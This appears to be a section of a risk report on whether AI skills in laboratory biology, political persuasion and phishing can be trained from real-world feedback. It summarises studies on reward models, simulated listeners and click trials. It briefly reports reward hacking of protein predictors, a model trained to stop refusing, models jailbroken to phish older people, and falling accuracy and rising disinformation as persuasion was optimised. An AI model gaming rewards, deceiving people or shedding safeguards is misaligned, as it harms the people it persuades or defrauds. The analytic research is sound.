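Skills can also fail to carry over from one laboratory to another. *WetRobo* (2026) compares two ways of controlling a robot that lifts the cap off a bottle. A model trained on demonstrations from one laboratory worked there but failed in a second. A coding agent that wrote instructions for the robot succeeded in both. The comparison covers only one simple task, but it suggests that a developer would need feedback from several laboratories.

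### Computer predictions as stand-in checkers

A developer could avoid the wait by rewarding a model whenever a computer program predicts that an experiment would succeed. How well this works depends on how often the prediction is right.

Anthropic tested such predictions in the protein project it published in August 2026. It asked Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to design small proteins that attach to particular target proteins, an early step in developing many drugs. The models used specialist programs to generate designs and predict which would work. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 of the selected designs. Of these, 354 attached to their targets, so the predictions were wrong for 73% of the designs tested.

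A 27% success rate is good for a drug developer, since 10% to 15% is typical. The developer can send a batch of designs to a laboratory and keep whatever works. If each design had an independent 27% chance of working, all 30 designs in a batch would fail less than once in 10,000 batches. But training a model on the predictions alone would reinforce failures nearly three times as often as successes.

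Such training could still help if the favoured designs work more often than the rejected ones. Anthropic's results can't show how large that difference is, because the companies tested only designs that Claude had selected. Testing a random sample of the designs the programs rejected would have shown how many of those work.

The errors also varied by target. Success rates ranged from 0% to 90%, and none of the 90 designs for one target had a confirmed success. If each design had an independent 27% chance, that would essentially never happen, so the programs must have been wrong about that target in some consistent way. A model trained on their predictions could learn to exploit such errors, a form of reward hacking. Laboratory tests could catch this, but they took weeks, and Anthropic didn't return the results to Claude for another attempt.

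A language model's assessment seems to be an even weaker substitute. In the first three Ginkgo rounds, a second model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. Some of the best mixtures came from low-scoring designs. The team dropped the scoring for the next two rounds, and costs kept falling.

Even the robots' measurements were partly a stand-in for the tests the team used to compare its cost with the old record. Those tests used small tubes that people filled by hand, while the robots used plates of tiny wells that let in less oxygen. Of the six best mixtures, the one with the lowest cost in tubes made the least protein in the robots' plates. The mixture that made the most protein in the plates still beat the old record, but it cost $466 per gram in tubes, compared with $422 for the lowest-cost mixture.

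### Noise and narrow measurements

At first, results from identical mixtures on the same Ginkgo plate often had a standard deviation of more than 40% of their average. Staff brought the typical figure down to 17% by changing how they prepared some ingredients. The robots also tested each mixture four times, which halves the random error in its average.

Red Queen Bio's scientists measured each variant only once during the search. When they retested the top eight, many of the gains shrank, as expected from random measurement error. If 44 variants all worked equally well and each measurement had a standard deviation of 30%, the best would still look about 66% better than average. Averaging four measurements of each variant would reduce this false gain to about 33%, but would require four times as many experiments.

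The choice of problem matters as much as the number of robots. The team in the Ginkgo project chose a protein that glows green because light gives a quick, clear measurement. Robots can't answer every biological question by measuring light. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is usually "a hard-hard problem", because a good answer is difficult both to find and to verify. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that a highly automated laboratory may still be able to do only a narrow range of physical work.

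*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an experiment shows whether a result occurred but doesn't test the model's explanation of why. A model could therefore become very good at improving one mixture while still misunderstanding the biology.

### Which limits would bind a malicious actor

Noise and narrow measurements would affect an attacker as much as a company, and probably more, since Ginkgo needed experienced staff to make its results reliable. Robots could do some of the handwork that novices failed at in Active Site's trial. But people still prepared and loaded materials for Ginkgo's robots, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work needed experienced operators. Models also misdiagnose physical problems. In an early test of Anthropic's instrument standard, Claude treated errors caused by foam in the samples as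 software bugs until researchers corrected it.

Cost would be a bigger obstacle for small groups than for governments. Ginkgo now sells remote access to its robots from $39 a run. If each run tested one attempt, 24,000 attempts would cost at least $936,000, compared with about $121 in computing for all of TU Wien's training. Testing many attempts in one run would lower the cost. Steering a search is also much cheaper than training. Red Queen Bio's scientists needed only 57 tests.

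The owner of a commercial laboratory can restrict how others use it. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the machines, and its software rejected designs with ingredients that weren't on an approved list. An attacker who owned the robots could remove those restrictions, but would have to buy, install and maintain the equipment. According to Inc. Russia, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy nevertheless warns that AI could let people without special training run experiments, including ones that produce dangerous agents.

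The most dangerous outcomes are the hardest to turn into feedback. No legitimate laboratory may release a disease to find out how it spreads among people, so developers can't train a model on the result. A malicious actor might ignore that rule, but still couldn't repeat the test thousands of times, keep it secret or get a clear answer quickly. Computer predictions wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody could check them against the real outcome without doing the same experiment.

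## Training AI to change political opinions

Persuasion gives faster but noisier feedback than laboratory biology. The forecast was that AI would improve at persuasion slowly unless someone built a usable way to measure it. In 2025, researchers from AISI and several universities built one from tens of thousands of conversations.

### A reward model trained on 56,283 conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with a model that argued for one side. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion afterwards between these participants and a control group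 that had no persuasive conversation. It was 9.4 points in the average condition.

The team then used conversations from the first experiment to try to make two open-weight Llama models more persuasive. It tried two methods, separately and together:

- Imitation: the researchers trained the models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.
- A reward model: they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect.

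The reward model did not change the Llama models' parameters. It served as a checker during the conversation, but could only estimate which reply would work best.

| Change | Models | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Open-weight Llama | 2.32 |
| Imitation | Open-weight Llama | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
| Reward model | Leading closed models | 0.63 |
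| Instruction to use facts and evidence | All | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computation in the first stage of training | All | 1.59 |
| Information about the listener | All | 0.43 |

Using the reward model raised the persuasive effect of the smaller Llama, which has eight billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model.

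However, a few lines telling the AI to use facts and evidence brought almost the same gain over a basic instruction to be persuasive as the reward model, which was built from 56,283 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues think the reward model could do better if it chose among replies written under different instructions, which their design didn't allow.

A simple formula helps explain why closed models gained less. If the replies' true persuasiveness and the reward model's scores both follow a normal distribution, picking the top-scoring reply improves on an average one by

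r × s × m,

where r is the correlation between the scores and true persuasiveness, s is how much the replies differ in persuasiveness, and m depends on the number of replies. With 12 replies m is about 1.63, and with 20 it is about 1.87, so extra replies soon stop helping much. If a model writes 12 equally persuasive replies, s is zero and even a perfect reward model adds nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that closed models' replies varied less because of the heavy training their developers had already given them.

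### What noise costs

To find out whether a change makes a model more persuasive, researchers have to compare two groups of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

conversations, where d is the difference and σ is the standard deviation of people's opinions after allowing for what they thought beforehand. Suppose σ is 20 points. (Raw answers vary more. If their standard deviation were 30, a correlation of about 0.75 between people's answers before and after would bring σ down to 20.)

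| Difference to detect | Where it occurred | Conversations per group | Total conversation time at 9 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 points | Between two versions of GPT-4o | about 510 | about 150 hours |
| 2.32 points | Reward model, Llama | about 1,170 | about 350 hours |
| 0.80 points | Reward model, closed models in the third experiment | about 9,800 | about 2,900 hours |
| 0.26 points | Imitation, Llama | about 93,000 | about 28,000 hours |

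The number of conversations needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the precision of the imitation result implies that σ was 18 or less.

Hundreds of people can talk to a model at once, so 350 hours of conversation could fit into a day. Money is a bigger constraint than time, though not a severe one. At £12 an hour, the rate the group paid participants in a later study, 350 hours would cost about £4,200. The 56,283 conversations used to build the reward model would cost about £100,000. A political party or a government could afford that, but £4,200 pays for testing only one change to a model.

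Once trained, a reward model can score any number of replies without anyone having to ask more people. Its scores could also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, but a model trained that way might learn to exploit errors in them. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try this, so their results show how much a reward model adds to the persuasiveness of a finished model, but not how persuasive a model could become if trained on the scores.

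Noise may also explain why imitation failed. Suppose the true quality of conversations has a standard deviation of 3 points, and differences between listeners add noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. If researchers keep the most successful sixth, those conversations will have moved opinion about 30 points more than average, but their true quality will be less than 1 point above average. Most of them succeeded because the listener was easy to persuade. A model that copies them learns little about persuasion, whereas the reward model could learn from failures as well as successes.

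Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments did seem to help in a smaller experiment. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. The researchers first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, so that it would stop refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. This second stage raised the average shift in opinion by 73%. A third stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added almost nothing.

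These results conflict with the larger study less than they seem to. The 73% gain is relative to a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so training on ordinary arguments may mostly have fixed its writing. The third stage reused data from the second, so the model had little new to learn. GPT-4's texts moved opinion no more than neutral texts did, although single messages from later GPT models had clear effects in Hackenburg's experiments.

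### More claims and less accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model must also have selected for something else, such as claims that suited the conversation.

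Accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. With the reward model, the Llama models' share of accurate claims, as rated by a fact-checking model, fell by 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Instructing the March version to use facts and evidence lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%.

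False claims don't seem to have caused the gains. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly may just get more of them wrong. Still, a reward that measures only the change in opinion doesn't reward accuracy, so a developer who wanted an honest persuader would also need to check its facts. The study's automated fact-checker agreed fairly well with professionals, so that check may be easier to build than a measure of persuasion.

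### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in a later series of experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. They also held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

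| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could be chance. Compared only with AI from the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

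AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to match their speed and message length. Normally, AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers slowed the AI to 92 seconds per reply and cut its messages to about 55 words. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better or worse than the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

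AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much relevant information it can write in a short time. General training provides the broad knowledge and fast writing this requires, so nobody needs to train a model on people's opinions. The comparison also put people at a disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Canvassers usually talk to people aloud, so they may have been less persuasive than usual in a text chat.

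In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective compares these increases, not total donations. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but AI's lead of 14.7p is more certain.

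A donation is much easier to check than an opinion because a program can record it immediately. A charity could use donations to train or select a persuasive model, and a fraudster could do the same with victims' payments.

### Whether newer models persuade better

AI's lead over experts shows a high level of skill, but not how fast that skill is growing. Newer models sometimes beat older ones in the 2025 experiments. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the version released less than eight months earlier. But GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger, scored 10.5 and 9.1. Among closed models, size and persuasiveness were not reliably linked.

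The 2026 experiments used six models, from ChatGPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best, which suggests some progress. But the overall average didn't rise as newer models were added. AI moved opinion by 13.9 points in the first two experiments, which mostly took place before Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The average across all three experiments, including the third from around April 2026, was about 12.9 points. These results make a large improvement over those months unlikely. They aren't evidence of a decline either, because the two figures come from slightly different statistical models and the researchers found no meaningful differences between experiments.

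A comparison with the 2025 study also suggests slow growth in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and other methods moved opinion by 15.9 points. A year later, newer models using the best instructions from that study didn't exceed this, despite longer conversations. The issues differed, so the comparison is rough. AISI's hacking time horizon, by contrast, was growing almost sixfold a year.

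But opinion scores can't grow sixfold in the same way, because the scale ends at 100 and many people already agree or won't change their minds. Persuasion scores could therefore level off even while the models keep improving. A better test would put several generations of models through the same conversations on the same issues and include people who strongly disagree, since their opinions have the most room to move.

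The forecast does worse on when AI reached expert level, because it predicted that hacking would get there first. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had about the same effect in the 2025 study as the elite debaters had in the later one. If the two studies are comparable, AI matched expert persuaders before April 2025, when a model first completed one of AISI's expert hacking tasks. Even if they aren't comparable, models had passed the debaters by late 2025, months before any model finished AISI's simulated corporate attack. AI may win at persuasion only because it writes faster, but speed is also a large part of its advantage in hacking.

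The evidence on what drives improvement is also mixed. A reward model built for persuasion added 2.32 points to open models and less than a point to closed ones, while OpenAI's general changes to GPT-4o added 3.5. This weakens the case that AI needs a specific measure of persuasion to get better at it. But OpenAI hasn't said what it changed, and ordinary post-training often rewards answers that people prefer, which may also teach a model to persuade.

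### Training against simulated listeners

Developers could avoid the cost of human participants by having a second language model play the listener. Each conversation would then take seconds, and the listener's change in opinion would serve as the reward.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* describes training a three-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning of this kind. During training, the model tried to persuade a larger Llama model, which gave its opinion on a seven-point scale. The table shows how far the smaller model shifted that opinion on average over three rounds of conversation, before and after training with one of two algorithms.

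| Simulated listener | Shift before training | Shift after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The gains carried over to simulated listeners that the model hadn't practised on, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. But the choice of listener affected the results far more than the training did. The same untrained persuader shifted Mistral's opinions six times as far as Llama's, and it isn't clear which of the two behaves more like a person. The 45 people in the study only judged whether the simulated listener's reactions were reasonable, and nobody tried to persuade them.

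Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, gave the persuader feedback after every turn. Their method works as follows:

1. The simulated listener, which has a hidden personality and reasons to resist, replies to the persuader.
2. A program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal.
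3. The program reads how much probability the listener gives to "yes" and to "no", then deletes the copy.
4. The persuader earns a reward if the answers have moved towards "yes" since the last turn, and a larger reward if the listener finally accepts.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters using feedback on each turn, and it won full acceptance in 52.5% of test conversations. The figure was 35.8% when they rewarded only the outcome and a judge's score of the whole conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model they tested without this training, reached 25.8%. Part of the advantage of feedback on each turn came from groups of conversations that all ended the same way, where it revealed differences between them.

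When that feedback was the only reward, full acceptance fell to 19.2%, because the persuader learned to make the listener more receptive without getting it to commit. The trained model did well against two other listener models, with acceptance rates of 45% and 75%. But all the listeners were AI, and a program can't read a person's probabilities as it can a model's. Liu and colleagues say it remains unknown whether the skill would work on humans.

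### Whether the gains carry over to people

El and Zou (2025) tested this directly in *Moloch's Bargain*, though on a much easier task than changing political opinions. They trained two small open-weight models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winners. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

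El and Zou then asked real people to choose between sales pitches. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so in this case the gain carried over almost completely to real people. But choosing the better of two product descriptions is different from changing a political belief, and they didn't report a similar human test for the election messages.

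Training also increased deception. After training on the audience's choices and comments, the Llama model won 54.9% of simulated elections against its original version. The share of its election messages that contained disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, despite instructions to be truthful. Most other combinations of model and task showed a similar pattern, but the same Llama model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

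Other work gives reasons to doubt that simulated listeners behave like people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their minds. The rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. Ordinary language models playing the listener didn't reproduce these patterns. A judge model rated their conversations 64.7 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people's.

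Moore and colleagues built a better simulated listener, which tracks several connected beliefs and updates them after each message. It scored 81.3, about the same as real people, although the judge was again a language model. Ordinary simulated listeners were too easily swayed by a naive persuader, and changing the simulation changed which leading AI models appeared most persuasive. A developer who picked the wrong simulation could therefore train a model in the wrong direction without noticing.

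A simulated listener that is perfectly rational could also mislead developers. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 persuaded 66% of human listeners in one experiment, compared with 45% for human persuaders. It mostly gave listeners a lot of information without first finding out what they knew or wanted. This would have failed against a rational simulated listener. Training against that listener might teach a model to ask better questions, but it would penalise a method that works on people.

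Simulated listeners meet Wei's conditions of fast checking and many checks at once, but may not meet the low-noise condition because their responses can be consistently wrong. Developers could correct for this by testing each version on people, and the sample sizes above suggest that a few tests would be affordable. Developers could also build simulations from real conversations. AISI doesn't allow researchers to share most of its transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with changes in opinion could help others train persuasive models.

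### One conversation and lasting influence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single conversations with paid participants, and the effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the later experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more likely to give a larger share of a new £1 bonus than those who had talked to canvassers.

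The effects of repeated conversations might add up. If ten conversations each caused a lasting shift of 1.9 points, the total would be 19 points, more than the immediate effect of one. But the second conversation may have less effect than the first, and people who resist once may keep resisting. Hackenburg and colleagues list cumulative effects among the questions for future research.

Influencing people over months also requires skills that these experiments didn't test. A persuader would have to keep people's attention without paying them, earn their trust, remember what they said and decide when to raise a subject. Someone running a campaign would also have to respond to opponents trying to persuade the same people, and choose whom to contact. These decisions are as hard to check as an intruder's choice of target, and many other things affect their results. An election has a definite result,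 but it happens only once every few years and doesn't show which messages affected the outcome.

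## Phishing and fraud, where victims' responses can be counted

Success is easier to check in fraud than in political persuasion, because a fraudster knows when money arrives, while a campaign may never learn which message changed a vote. In phishing, a common form of social engineering, an attacker seeks access or money by posing as a legitimate sender in a message. Spear phishing is tailored to one person. A program can count clicks, replies and payments much as it counts captured flags in a hacking test, but only if someone contacts real people.

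### Trials that counted clicks

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people in and around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups and recorded who clicked a link. In the control group, which received an adapted spam email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

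Each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between the AI and the experts could be off by roughly 28 percentage points either way. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The study reappeared in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), but its results are for models from 2024.

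In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI phishing can work on older people, but not whether it works better than ordinary phishing. Emails from Meta's model drew eight clicks from 91 and those from xAI's Grok drew three from 83, but chance could explain the difference. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

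*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which included 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its security training.

| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
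| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation raised the click rate about 1.8 times among staff with public information online. Generic emails to these staff had an average click rate of about 6%, compared with 10.4% for the AI's personalised emails, counting only delivered emails. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the rate, but that comparison is less fair because most of the generic emails went to staff without public information online, while the personalised ones went only to staff with it.

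The researcher who wrote the personalised emails by hand had the same information as the AI and spent seven minutes on each. The AI emails came from small open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, whereas Heiding's team had used leading closed models and compared them with a single expert email. Both results can therefore hold, because a strong model may match one good email sent to everyone while a weak model does worse than a person who writes to each target individually.

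The Braunschweig rates may be low because staff knew a phishing exercise was coming. The university also let the emails past its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

### Stated intentions and a week of conversation

More personal information did not always help the AI. In Braunschweig, staff with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate for everyone else. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to lose specific details when they had a lot to summarise.

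In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they asked people what they would do. They had 180 US workers rate emails written by GPT-4o with four levels of workplace detail. Each extra level raised the odds that someone chose "open the link" by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. However, the participants knew the emails were simulated and had supplied the details themselves. The Braunschweig models had to find such details online and may have found wrong or irrelevant ones. Surveys like this are cheaper and safer than sending real phishing emails, but what people say they would do may not predict whether they click.

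Many frauds depend on a long conversation instead of one email. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which criminals build a close relationship with someone before drawing them into a fake investment. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

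The participants also trusted the AI more. But the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The result suggests AI can build trust over a week, but it doesn't show how many people would have handed over money.

### Why a click is a poor stand-in for a completed fraud

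| Signal | Speed | Noise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Minutes to days | Moderate: the topic and the recipient matter as well as the writing | About 3 cents per AI email in Braunschweig |
| Compliance after a long conversation | Days to weeks | High in small studies | Many messages per person |
| Payment | Often within a day, but weeks or months for romance-baiting | Clear when it happens, but rare | A complete fraud, with a real victim |

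Payments can arrive quickly. *2026 fraud forecast* (Ifrim, 2026) cites a survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets in which 64% of scams were over within a day. Many frauds give feedback much faster than laboratory biology does.

Noise is a bigger problem. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, describes one in which 7,225 students each received one of eight test emails. The most successful email drew clicks from 37.3% of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3%. Changing the topic can therefore affect clicks more than any improvement in the writing.

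A hacking agent can attack 16 identical copies of a program, so differences in the results come from what the agent did. A fraudster can't do this with one person, because that person will remember the first attempt. Sixteen independent attempts need 16 people, and some will succeed only because those people were busy or trusting.

Rare outcomes also need far larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual standard of significance, a tester needs about

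n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people for each version of a message. A rise in clicks from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 people per version. If only one click in 100 led to a payment, the same proportional improvement in payments would take about 430,000.

Clicks are therefore the practical thing to count, but they can mislead. Someone may click out of curiosity and then leave, or enter a password that a second login check makes useless. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. A model rewarded for clicks could learn to attract many people who would never pay. According to Gressel and colleagues, romance-baiting groups drop people who have little money or keep expressing doubts.

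Researchers can measure whether people enter data after clicking a link, as well as whether they click. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written emails across roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. The researchers also questioned 34 people who had entered data.

*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), another account of the same work, reports that the two kinds of email had very similar results. Even after stealing a password, an attacker still has to use it to steal money, and no ethics board would let researchers do that.

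### Experimenters, criminal groups and advertising platforms

Researchers can assign messages at random, which makes their comparisons trustworthy. But they work with few people and usually record nothing after the click. The Braunschweig trial delivered about 6,900 emails in a single campaign. Repeating it many times on the same staff would teach them to recognise the emails.

Criminal groups can observe payments and don't need anyone's consent. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with romance-baiting operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust through text conversations, and then senior staff took over to get the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

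Such a group has thousands of conversations with known outcomes, but they are not a controlled experiment. Its workers choose whom to pursue, several people may handle one victim, and a payment may follow weeks of messages, so it is hard to tell which message mattered. Insiders also said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than using AI to run whole conversations.

A large advertising platform has response data and can run experiments. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write advertisements. Meta collected past advertisements that differed only in their text, trained a reward model on which ones drew more clicks, and used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning.

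Meta then tested the result for ten weeks with 34,849 advertisers, half of whom used an older version that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. The click rate was about 3.1% with the older version and 3.3% with the new one, a relative gain of 6.7%, with a plausible range from under 1% to about 13%.

Meta would have preferred to reward purchases, but Jiang and colleagues say these were too rare and noisy, so it used clicks. A fraudster who wanted to reward payments would have the same problem and far less data. The modest gain doesn't show how much training on responses could achieve, because Meta used a small model and only one round of past data, and compared it with a model already trained to write advertisements.

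### No public evidence of training on victims' responses

Meta's project shows that a company can train a language model on people's clicks. By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published evidence that anyone had done the same with the clicks, replies or payments of phishing or fraud victims.

The trials came close to training a model on victims' responses. The tool built by Heiding and colleagues recorded clicks and could use them to revise its instructions, but they did not try to retrain a model. Czybik and colleagues trained a model to produce better-structured output, but they used made-up profiles and emails written by GPT-4o. Some romance-baiting managers share ChatGPT instructions that have worked well, but this leaves the model itself unchanged.

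Criminals could train an open-weight model on victims' responses and would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule it out. But the models in these trials could already write phishing emails that worked, without any such training, which makes the extra effort less attractive. This result also fits the evidence from political persuasion, where general training produced most of the skill.

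### More fraud, with little evidence of greater skill

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land. Of these, 22,364 (about 2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (about 4%) of the losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) notes that the centre's annual report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

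The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. This doesn't mean that AI made fraudsters twice as effective, because a larger share of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to be expensive with or without AI. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is 71%, compared with 41% of all losses. The FBI also says its AI figures may be too low, since victims often can't tell whether a message came from a model.

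Figures for all fraud point in different directions:

| Source | What it counts | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Reported internet crime | $20.9 billion | Up 26% |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Reported fraud | $15.9 billion | Up 27% |
| Javelin Strategy & Research | Scams | $10.7 billion | Down 45% |

The Federal Trade Commission's figure comes from Apetrei (2026), *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*. Javelin's comes from Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing*, which reports that more scammers now steal information to use later instead of taking money at once. If so, even a count of payments would miss many successful deceptions.

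Most of the increase in losses seems to come from a rise in the number of complaints. Complaints to the FBI rose by about 17% from nearly 860,000 in 2024, while the average loss rose by only about 7%. But complaints could have risen because scammers sent more messages, because their messages were more convincing, or because victims were more willing to report. Among Americans over 60, reported losses rose by about 60% to $7.7 billion, according to AARP, an organisation for older people. That figure covers all internet crime, and nobody knows how much of the rise AI caused.

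The tools fraudsters use provide more direct evidence of volume. PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026) reports that phishing pages found on nine developer platforms and AI app builders increased more than fourfold in two years, to 10,600. AI developers' own reports also mostly measure volume, by counting accounts and networks. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI said in 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks. That count doesn't show how often the networks deceived anyone.

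An AI that is less persuasive than a person can still do a lot of harm by sending many more emails. The Braunschweig researcher spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails and got 24 clicks. In the same time, the AI system could have written about 930 emails on a single processor, which would have drawn about 93 clicks at a click rate of 10%.

To measure AI's skill at phishing, researchers would need to count attempts as well as successes, and test each new model on the same kind of recipients and against the same human comparison. The existing trials don't do this. Czybik and colleagues cite an early study in which AI emails reached click rates of up to 44% and human ones up to 79%. In 2024 the rate was 54% for both, and in Braunschweig it was 10% for AI emails and 24% for human ones. The recipients, the models and the effort people put into their emails all changed between studies, so these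 numbers don't show whether AI is getting better at phishing or how fast.

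## Access rules and safeguards for skills that grow at different speeds

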